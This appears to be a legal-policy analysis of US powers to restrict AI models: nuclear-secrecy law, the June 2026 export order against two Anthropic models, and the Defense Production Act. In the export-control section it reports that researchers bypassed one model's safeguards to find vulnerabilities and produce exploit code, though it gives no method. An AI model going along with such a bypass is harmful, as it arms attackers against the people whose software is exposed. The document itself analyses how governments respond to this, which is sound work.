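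The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged no harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Because all the errors were missed harmful prompts, the 3.8% of all prompts it got wrong are the same prompts as the 5.2% of harmful ones it missed. Harmful prompts therefore made up about 73% of the test (3.8 divided by 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, the classifier missed about 11 of roughly 219 harmful ones and correctly passed about 81 harmless ones.

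Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the 81. Among real users, almost all nuclear conversations are harmless, so even a small error rate would produce many more false alarms than true ones. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

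The classifier can only infer a person's purpose from the conversation, although Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described it as able to tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets. It also doesn't identify Restricted Data. It looks for warning signs that officials were willing to share with a private company, and a conversation could contain none of them and still reveal a secret. Using the classifier shows that a developer took care, which might help to rebut a claim that it expected harm, but doesn't prove that its model never communicates Restricted Data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without the classifier.

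The partnership is also voluntary, and an unrelated dispute can disrupt it. Anthropic has said it hopes to expand its work with the Energy Department, which includes the use of Claude at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory. But President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. In March 2026 the Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the technology, according to Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

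Other developers have closer ties with the government than they did in 2024, though little of the work they have disclosed concerns nuclear secrets. OpenAI has researchers with security clearances who advise the national laboratories on AI safety, and it expected this work to lead to joint projects on nuclear and other weapons risks. CIO Dive reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their models before release. CAISI is a Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with their developers, and it already had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These tests cover the models' capabilities in general.

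The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body, also has a nuclear programme. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes plans for member companies to develop a common understanding of nuclear threats, tests and safeguards. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) summarises research on the theft of civilian nuclear materials and the sabotage of civilian facilities. These are serious risks, but much of the relevant information, such as the layout of a power station, is not Restricted Data.

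The government has also built more places where it could run classified tests. In June 2026 NNSA announced a cloud system, set up with Amazon Web Services, for information up to the level of Secret Restricted Data. NNSA presented the system as part of its digital modernisation, but it could presumably also be used to test commercial models.

Outsiders can learn very little about the results of any nuclear-related testing of AI models. The system card Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 summarizes its findings on catastrophic risk under one heading for chemical and biological weapons and another for the model's autonomy, but has no such heading for nuclear weapons.

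### Whether the Act displaces state laws

If the Act covers AI, it might also prevent states from passing their own laws on nuclear risks from models. Zhang and Henderson give the example of California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. The bill would have made developers of certain large models liable for mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that their models helped to create.

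Their argument relies on field pre-emption, the rule that states can't legislate on a subject that federal law occupies completely, even if the state law doesn't contradict the federal one. They say the Atomic Energy Act already controls the spread of nuclear weapons information and has no savings clause, a provision that preserves state law. The federal government may therefore have sole authority to regulate the risk that a model will reveal nuclear secrets.

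The preemption argument is plausible for a state law that told developers which nuclear information their models may disclose. It is less convincing for a law like SB 1047, which would have imposed liability for deaths and injuries. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that federal law occupied the field of nuclear safety but held that it did not bar punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination. If a state can make a company pay for contamination in a field that federal law occupies, it can perhaps do the same for harm that a model helps to cause. The Act also has something like a savings clause in section 2021(k), which preserves the states' power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". But that provision qualifies only its own section, and Congress wasn't thinking of secrecy when it wrote it.

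Even if Zhang and Henderson are right, only the nuclear part of such a law would be preempted, because the Act does not cover chemical or biological weapons. A state law that required developers to publish their safety plans would probably survive too, unless it forced a company to publish a test result that was Restricted Data. In that case the two laws would conflict directly and the federal one would prevail.

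Anthropic argues in a policy paper that courts should not read federal AI law as displacing state law by implication, and that Congress should not displace state law unless it first enacts a rigorous federal system. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, and its proposal concerns future legislation, so it doesn't settle whether the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 displaces state law.

### An open-weight model a week from release

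Suppose an American company plans to publish the weights of a new model next Monday. It has voluntarily given a copy to NNSA, whose staff are testing it in a classified facility. They use a version without safety training, because anyone who downloads the weights could remove that training. On Tuesday the model describes part of a weapon, and the testers recognise the description as accurate and secret.

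The testers should first check that the secret came from the model and not from their own questions, since people who know the answer can easily give hints. They should also count how often the model gets it right. If it gives one correct description among fifty wrong ones, a user without a clearance may be unable to tell which one is correct. The company would raise both points in court.

Energy Department classification officials then compare the answer with what the Department already protects. If it matches, they can treat the answer as Restricted Data immediately. If the model has produced something new from public sources, the answer is privately generated information, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would have to sign a decision within days. The Federal Register notice that follows might draw attention to the model.

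On Wednesday the Department would probably telephone the company and ask it to wait. The company might delay the release while it retrains the model, or release the model only as a hosted service with a filter. If nobody at the company has a clearance, the Department can say little more than that the model reveals something it shouldn't.

If the company insists on publishing, the Department asks the Attorney General to go to court under section 2280. In 1979 the government obtained a temporary restraining order the day after it sued *The Progressive*, so an order by Friday is realistic. The government would ask the judge to bar the company from publishing or sharing the weights, even in slightly altered form. It would submit the model's answer and the testers' statements in secret. It would have to show that the weights incorporate Restricted Data, that publishing them would communicate it,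 and that the company now has reason to believe harm will follow. Wednesday's telephone call helps prove the last point. The company would argue that the model can derive the secret but doesn't contain it, that the facts are public, and that an injunction would violate the First Amendment.

Without NNSA's copy of the model, the Department would have needed another way to get evidence. Zhang and Henderson say that the Secretary of Energy could issue a subpoena to examine a model's outputs. A subpoena can demand existing records, such as the company's own test results. Whether it could make the company run new tests for the government is less clear, and a week would leave little time to argue about that.

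Suppose the testers found the secret a day after the company published the weights. A court could stop the company from distributing more copies but could not recall those already downloaded, many of them abroad. A lawsuit would also reveal which model to download to anyone seeking the secret. The Department might well say nothing, as its no-comment rule suggests, and hope that nobody else finds the secret in the model.

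Prosecution would also be difficult, because the company had no specific warning when it published the weights. But if it kept distributing them after officials told it what the model could do, prosecutors could charge it over the later copies.

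## Export controls and the June 2026 order against two Claude models

The Atomic Energy Act restricts one kind of secret, wherever it appears. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers a much wider range of technology, but only when it leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. Export controls can apply to services and information as well as goods (Cremean 2026). Before June 2026, the government had applied them to AI almost entirely by restricting chips. That month, the Commerce Department used them to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and within hours no customer anywhere could use either one.

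### What the law counts as an export

BIS writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to goods, software and "technology". The Act defines technology as information, "in tangible or intangible form", that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The regulations say "required" instead of "necessary", as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in its briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under either word, information counts as technology only if it is needed for an item. Blueprints for a machine tool qualify, and an engineer's spoken explanation of them can too.

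Sending or taking an item out of the United States is an export. Sharing technology or source code (the form of a program that people write and read) within the country can also count as one, called a deemed export, if the recipient is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. For example, if a company in Texas shows controlled blueprints to an Indian engineer on its staff, it has "released" technology to her and, in law, exported it to India. The destination is the country of the recipient's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

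Whether an export needs a licence depends first on the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a classification number. Most ordinary goods aren't on the list and can go to most countries without a licence. But Part 744 of the regulations can require a licence even for an unlisted item, depending on who will receive it and what they will use it for. Is-informed letters often rely on Part 744. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing broader public rules.

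Section 734.7 excludes published material from the regulations. Software or technology counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further.

A company that wilfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and the people responsible face up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines and take away a company's right to export. Unlike the Energy Department in the *Progressive* case, BIS doesn't have to persuade a judge before its order becomes binding. A company that thinks the order is unlawful can negotiate, sue, or disobey and risk prosecution.

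### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking, and was generally available. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it.

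Reports conflict on whether officials had agreed to the release. Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, cite a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable and had approved it. 9to5Mac relays an Axios report that the administration had tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces this wording from Bloomberg. The requirement covered foreign members of Anthropic's own staff, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90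 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models, also lost access.

Talks began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. Tom Brown, a co-founder of the company, later met Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei kept a lower profile, according to Fortune (2026). Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

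On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 named American institutions, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and found the safeguards for these partners appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because officials could list everyone who would have it. Semafor also reports that the government had thought some earlier Mythos partners were too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

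Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on June 30, after BIS had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the two models (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned to customers worldwide the next day. Mythos returned only to approved American organisations, and Anthropic continued to negotiate wider access.

Lutnick's withdrawal letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, which represented a customer suing over the order, complains that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave no right to a hearing or appeal. The criticism seems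 fair despite the firm's interest in the case, because Anthropic can't know in advance what would count as a breach.

### The two accounts of the danger

Amazon's researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The government and Anthropic roughly agree on these facts.

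The government considered the bypass very serious. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed controls only after it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and the company's. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (Atlantic Council, 2026). Another senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In his letter, Lutnick also expressed the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might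 use the models.

Anthropic regarded the bypass as minor. On the day of the order, it wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. When it later tested other models on the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. The company added that thousands of hours of testing before release, some of it with the US and British governments, had found no universal way around the safeguards. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all releases if the same standard applied to everyone. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter in support.

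Anthropic's comparison is the only test result either side has published on how much the bypass would help an attacker. It is good evidence of what Amazon demonstrated, but weaker evidence of how far a determined attacker could have gone with the same bypass, because the model behind Fable's safeguards was also the one in Mythos, which Anthropic calls better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. Officials with only a few hours to decide might reasonably stop access first and settle the technical argument later. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive for roughly this reason.

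But officials had more than two weeks after that, and they haven't published their analysis. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said CAISI is responsible for assessing models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the original safeguards were that strong, the government still has to explain why this particular gap in them justified a worldwide order.

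The explanation for the order matters more because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the administration had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The dispute and the reports fed suspicions of retaliation, but they don't prove it.

Anthropic eventually addressed the problem with a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Fable itself apparently stayed the same, which suggests that officials were worried much more about what unknown users could get it to write than about its underlying technology.

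### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's first ground was section 744.22(b) of the regulations. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of any item "subject to" the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The item does not have to be on the control list. Mayer Brown thinks the finding of risk had a factual basis, given what people already knew about the models' hacking abilities.

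The order's scope is harder to defend. Section 744.22 names particular countries and users, while the order covered every foreigner, including Canadian programmers and the British government's testers. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. The Atlantic Council objects that end-use rules target defined uses, such as building a weapon, and that BIS did not tie its order to any such use.

The government can answer that a Chinese intelligence officer is unlikely to sign up under his own name from Beijing and would probably use an account in a third country, so an order limited to the named countries would be easy to evade. But he could also use an American's account, which the order didn't restrict. The argument would also justify worldwide controls on almost anything a spy might want, and it leaves the word "specific" with little meaning.

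The second ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a provision of the 2018 Act that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Its wording helps the government in one respect, because one example it gives of an interim control is informing a person that a licence is required, which fairly describes what an is-informed letter does.

However, section 4817 applies to technologies that officials have first identified through a process involving several departments and public comment. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the required process and whether other models that remained unrestricted had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

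Kessler testified a month later that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters don't need one, unlike licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also review. That may be a sufficient defence under section 744.22, but it is a weak one under section 4817, where the interagency process determines which technologies qualify for control at all. The government could point out that in 2018 BIS included AI in a list of possible emerging technologies on which it sought public comment, but asking for comments on a whole field is much less specific than identifying a particular model.

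Both grounds also assume that the models were items the regulations cover. Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word was plainly not meant to refer to AI models. Technology must also be necessary or required for some other item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify one.

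### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Someone in Toronto who uses Fable sends a prompt to a server and receives an answer, but never receives the weights or source code. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws about transfers of sensitive technology to cover mere use of a model.

BIS had taken a narrower view for years. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it considered companies that let customers use computers or software over the internet. The 2009 opinion treated the supply of computing power as a service, which the regulations do not cover. The 2011 opinion applied that reasoning to deemed exports and the foreign staff who maintain a cloud company's systems. The 2014 opinion concerned software that customers use online without downloading it. According to Mayer Brown, the resulting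 position is that remote access isn't an export unless technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are still on the BIS website, and the industry has relied on them widely.

Advisory opinions don't bind BIS the way a statute does, so it could change its position. None of the three opinions concerned a service that might write a working cyberattack on request. Still, an agency would normally explain why it was reversing a position companies had relied on for 17 years, and it would be odd to do that in a private letter to one company.

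A 2016 BIS rule also poses a difficulty for the government. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, BIS said that technology is released only when it is revealed. Briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily enough, and neither is "theoretical or potential access". A person can use Fable for months without learning how it is built.

The essay also compares models with object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't easily read. Giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of reconstructing a model from its answers should make sharing the answers one. This is a good argument about foreigners inside the country, but it is weaker for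 users abroad, because sending object code out of the United States is an ordinary export. For those users, the better argument is that the model stays on its server.

Commerce would probably rely on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, copied its models' abilities this way. The danger is real, but it comes from bulk use. A lawyer who asks for help with one contract learns nothing that would let her rebuild Fable. Distillation might therefore justify requiring a licence for customers who send millions of prompts, but it doesn't justify treating every prompt as an export.

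Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that some of a model's *answers* could be technology, a theory that avoids most of these problems. The regulations cover certain equipment and software for cyberattacks, and an answer that tells a user how to develop or use them might be "information necessary" for that purpose. The company would clearly have released the answer, because the user would have it on her screen. If she were in Toronto, the answer would also have left the United States.

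This seems the government's best argument for controlling what a hosted model produces, but it doesn't support the order Lutnick issued. Most answers have nothing to do with controlled items, and the letter named the models rather than any kind of answer. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that answers nobody has yet requested are only potentially accessible, which raises the problem with the 2016 rule again. Rozenshtein himself concludes that a ban on all foreign use needs a preventive justification, in which officials show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. Whether they were too weak depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

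The order had a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's own employees. Model weights are the clearest example of "technology" in an AI company, and letting a foreign engineer handle them is probably a "release". But Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials. Two weeks later, the government exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos.

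The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the regulations, a power Lutnick claimed to have already. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote on June 30. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that legislators thought BIS lacked the power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt. Even if the bill became law, the government would have to show that a model is an item subject to the regulations.

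Another, more practical objection comes from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, which argues that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints, and that a cloud service has none. Customers register with little more than an email address, cheap software can disguise their location, and any American can forward an answer abroad. The June order, however, took effect within hours because every use of the models depended on servers that one company could switch off. A hosted model therefore seems unusually easy to shut down for everyone, but very hard to block only for foreigners.

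### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in court. Legion is an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It sued on June 23 in the federal court in Washington, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

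MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order exceeded both the 2018 Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) explains that Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, arguing that the executive cannot decide who may use the most advanced AI models unless Congress clearly authorizes it. Legion made a free-speech argument too.

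No court ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Legion could have argued that the dispute was still live, since Commerce had expressly kept the option of reimposing the controls. But it was a small company whose software was working again, so it had little reason to pay for further litigation.

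The government therefore keeps an untested power. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers who skip the voluntary review President Trump set up on June 2 now know that BIS can restrict the spread of their models. The threat can work even if the legal theory behind it is weak, because a developer that sued would have to keep its model offline while competitors went on selling theirs, or keep it running and risk prosecution.

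### Model weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

Export law suits model weights much better than access to a model, because weights are a file that can be sent across a border. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the control list. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, if the models were closed (their developers do not release the weights). The rule exempted models whose weights are public, as *The Open Weight Paradox* explains.

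Sources disagree about whether and when the rule was rescinded. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, but that date is several months too early. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the rescission to May 2025. Just Security reports only that Commerce announced in May 2025 that it "would rescind" the rule, and Mayer Brown, writing more than a year later, describes a policy of non-enforcement.

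The cautious descriptions are probably the accurate ones. On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would repeal the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, but a repeal normally requires another published rule. If no formal repeal followed, entry 4E091 is still part of the regulations. Officials could then try to revive it without writing a new rule, although a company that had relied on the announcement would have a strong argument that this was unfair.

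BIS doesn't need entry 4E091 to stop a particular transfer. If it learned that an American developer was about to copy its weights to a data centre in a country of concern, it could send the developer an is-informed letter under section 744.22. The regulations were written for this kind of case, in which an identifiable item is going to an identifiable recipient. They are less useful against theft, because a hacker who steals the weights won't apply for a licence and can be punished under export law only if someone catches him.

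BIS could impose a standing control on a class of models through 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items it wants to restrict before it has worked out a permanent entry. Mayer Brown suggests using it to tell all developers which technical thresholds concern the government. In January 2020 BIS used the category for AI software that analyses satellite images. A 0Y521 control must be published and applies to everyone who makes the item, so it would avoid the complaint that Commerce had singled out one company.

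### Open weights

The exclusion in section 734.7 covers published weights, such as those a developer posts for anyone to download and pass on. It seems doubtful that Anthropic could have used this exclusion for Fable, though *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that it might have, because the model was so widely available. The public could use Fable but could not obtain it, and a developer that says access releases nothing can hardly also say that access publishes the model.

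Before publication, the weights are private, so BIS could send the developer a letter requiring a licence. The developer would reply that publishing itself takes software out of the regulations. BIS has accepted that people may publish most software and technology without asking, but it has made exceptions. Since 2020, for example, files that let a computer-controlled machine produce a gun have remained subject to the regulations even when someone posts them on the open internet. BIS could write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models. A public rule would be safer than a letter, because section 734.7 is itself a regulation. Any such exception would face a free-speech challenge.

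Open weights would also be awkward to license. Another article in Just Security argues that export controls would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access. So in practice, BIS would have to either allow publication or forbid it. The article also argues that the controls would do little about misuse by Americans.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate, since running a large model for many users takes many of them. But chip controls wouldn't stop someone from running a small model on a computer they already own.

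Export law is weaker still against open models from abroad, because a Chinese company that publishes its own weights is exporting from China and an American who downloads them is importing. The government could argue that a model distilled from Claude contains American technology, but it would have to establish that Claude's answers are technology, and section 734.7 might exclude the published model anyway. In the summer of 2026 some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, Lawfare reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", which would mean using emergency economic powers rather than export law.

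## What the Defense Production Act can and cannot compel

Unlike export controls, the Defense Production Act gives the president power over American companies at home, whoever their customers are. Congress passed it in September 1950 to supply the Korean War, and later presidents have also used it for non-military purposes such as delivering baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. In 1953 Congress let four of its seven titles expire, including the power to requisition property, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The surviving titles are Title I, on government orders and the allocation of supplies; Title III, on paying for production; and Title VII, which contains general provisions, including a power to demand information.

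Nearly all of these powers help the government obtain something, but an official worried about a dangerous model usually wants to stop a company from making or releasing it. The table gives an example of what each power might require.

| Power | From an AI developer | From a cloud company | Could it restrict a model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priority (Title I) | Serve defence users before other customers | Give a weapons laboratory the next available chips | Only by delaying other work |
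| Compelled acceptance (Title I) | Accept a contract to supply a model | Accept a contract to rent out chips | No |
| Allocation (Title I) | Reserve part of a hosted service for defence users | Stop using a cluster for a stated purpose | Possibly, but untested |
| Payment (Title III) | Build a model for government use, with a subsidy | Build a secure data centre, with a loan | Only through conditions the company accepts |
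| Information (Title VII) | Report training runs and test results | Report large clusters of chips | No |
| Voluntary agreement (Title VII) | Join rivals in delaying risky releases | Join rivals in refusing to host risky training runs | Yes, if the companies consent |

### Priority orders and allocation

Under Title I, certain agencies can attach a priority rating to a contract. The supplier must then put that work ahead of lower-rated and unrated work, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. The rating passes down the supply chain, so a military contractor with a rated order places rated orders with its own suppliers. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can't refuse a rated order on the grounds that it has already promised the capacity to an ordinary customer. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to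 $10,000, and the government can also ask a court for an injunction.

Agencies regularly use priority ratings to put defence purchases, including software, ahead of other orders. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes this power from two broader and much less familiar ones in the same provision of Title I: requiring a company to accept a contract in the first place, and allocating "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. The government used allocation during the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that it has barely used the power since. He describes the broad wording as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into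 legislation when no one is watching".

Allocation is the only compulsory power in the Act that can clearly forbid a company to do something. Under Commerce's rules, an allocation order may require a company to stop producing an item or stop using a facility for a given purpose. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the power to hold back exports of masks and medical gloves. An order forbidding a cloud company to use a cluster for a particular training run would therefore at least be of a kind the rules provide for.

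The harder problem is that allocation is meant to secure supplies the country needs. Officials kept masks in the country because American hospitals needed them, but restricting a model because it is dangerous would not serve that purpose. Commerce's rules also allow allocation only when priority orders can't meet defence needs or would severely disrupt the economy, and they require officials to spread the burden equitably among suppliers. An order aimed at one developer would be hard to fit within those limits.

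The president may also have to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this condition as applying to all of Title I, but the statute's wording requires the finding only for controls on a material's general distribution in the civilian market. A president could plausibly make this finding about advanced chips, but it would be odd to call model weights scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost.

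### Money, information and voluntary agreements

Title III provides loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. In October 2026 the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The Pentagon has also used the title to buy shares, although the Act doesn't explicitly authorise equity investments. In July 2025 the rare-earth mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock and become its largest shareholder. A similar stake in an AI developer could give officials some influence over its model releases, but a company can decline Title III money if it doesn't want the conditions attached.

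Title VII lets the president obtain information from "any person" as necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. Refusing can lead to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000, though that sum is little to a large developer. The government must keep most of what it collects confidential. The power also covers inspecting premises and property, so officials might argue that it lets them test a model on the company's computers. They would still need another law to act on the results.

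The same title protects voluntary agreements between competitors. Rival developers who agreed to hold back their products would ordinarily risk an antitrust lawsuit. The Act gives them a defence against such a suit if the president finds a threat to national defence or preparedness and the Attorney General approves the agreement. Developers could agree that none of them will release a model that passes a certain test of bioweapons capability until its safeguards have passed a separate test. This seems the most natural way to use the Act for safety, but a developer that doesn't join the agreement can still release whatever it likes.

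### The reporting order of 2023

President Biden's reporting requirement of October 2023, part of Executive Order 14110, relied on the Defense Production Act's power to demand information. It applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

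A cluster of the minimum reportable size, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs achieve well under half that speed, so a month is more realistic.

Developers above the threshold had to report on training, weights and red-teaming, but they could start a run without getting permission or waiting for a reply. In January 2024 the White House said the Commerce Department was using the Act to compel reports, and in September BIS proposed collecting them every quarter. BIS had not adopted that rule when President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

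Republicans had called the reporting requirement "overreach". The legal objection concerned the purpose of the information power. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that Title VII plays a marginal role in the Act, and that agencies more commonly understand its information power as a way to examine companies' records and find weak points in supply chains. In an attempt to meet this objection, the order described its aim as the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence.

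That justification fits some reports better than others. A government assessing its industrial base would want to know the number and location of large computing clusters. A test of whether a model helps people make pathogens has much less to do with the country's productive capacity, unless an unsafe model counts as a defective supply. No court appears to have ruled on the point. The rescission ended Biden's use of the power but not the power itself, so another president could order similar reports while the Act remains in force.

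### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon made the next attempt to use the Act on an AI company, seeking fewer restrictions on its use of Claude rather than trying to prevent a model's release. Its contract with Anthropic barred using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, terms the Pentagon had originally accepted. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed in a memorandum that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Dario Amodei and threatened to invoke the Act unless Anthropic agreed to the Pentagon's terms by Friday.

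The legal analysis depends heavily on what an order would require, which Hegseth didn't publicly specify. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. The Pentagon would have had a strong case if it had wanted only faster access to the same Claude that other customers buy, but the dispute wasn't about speed.

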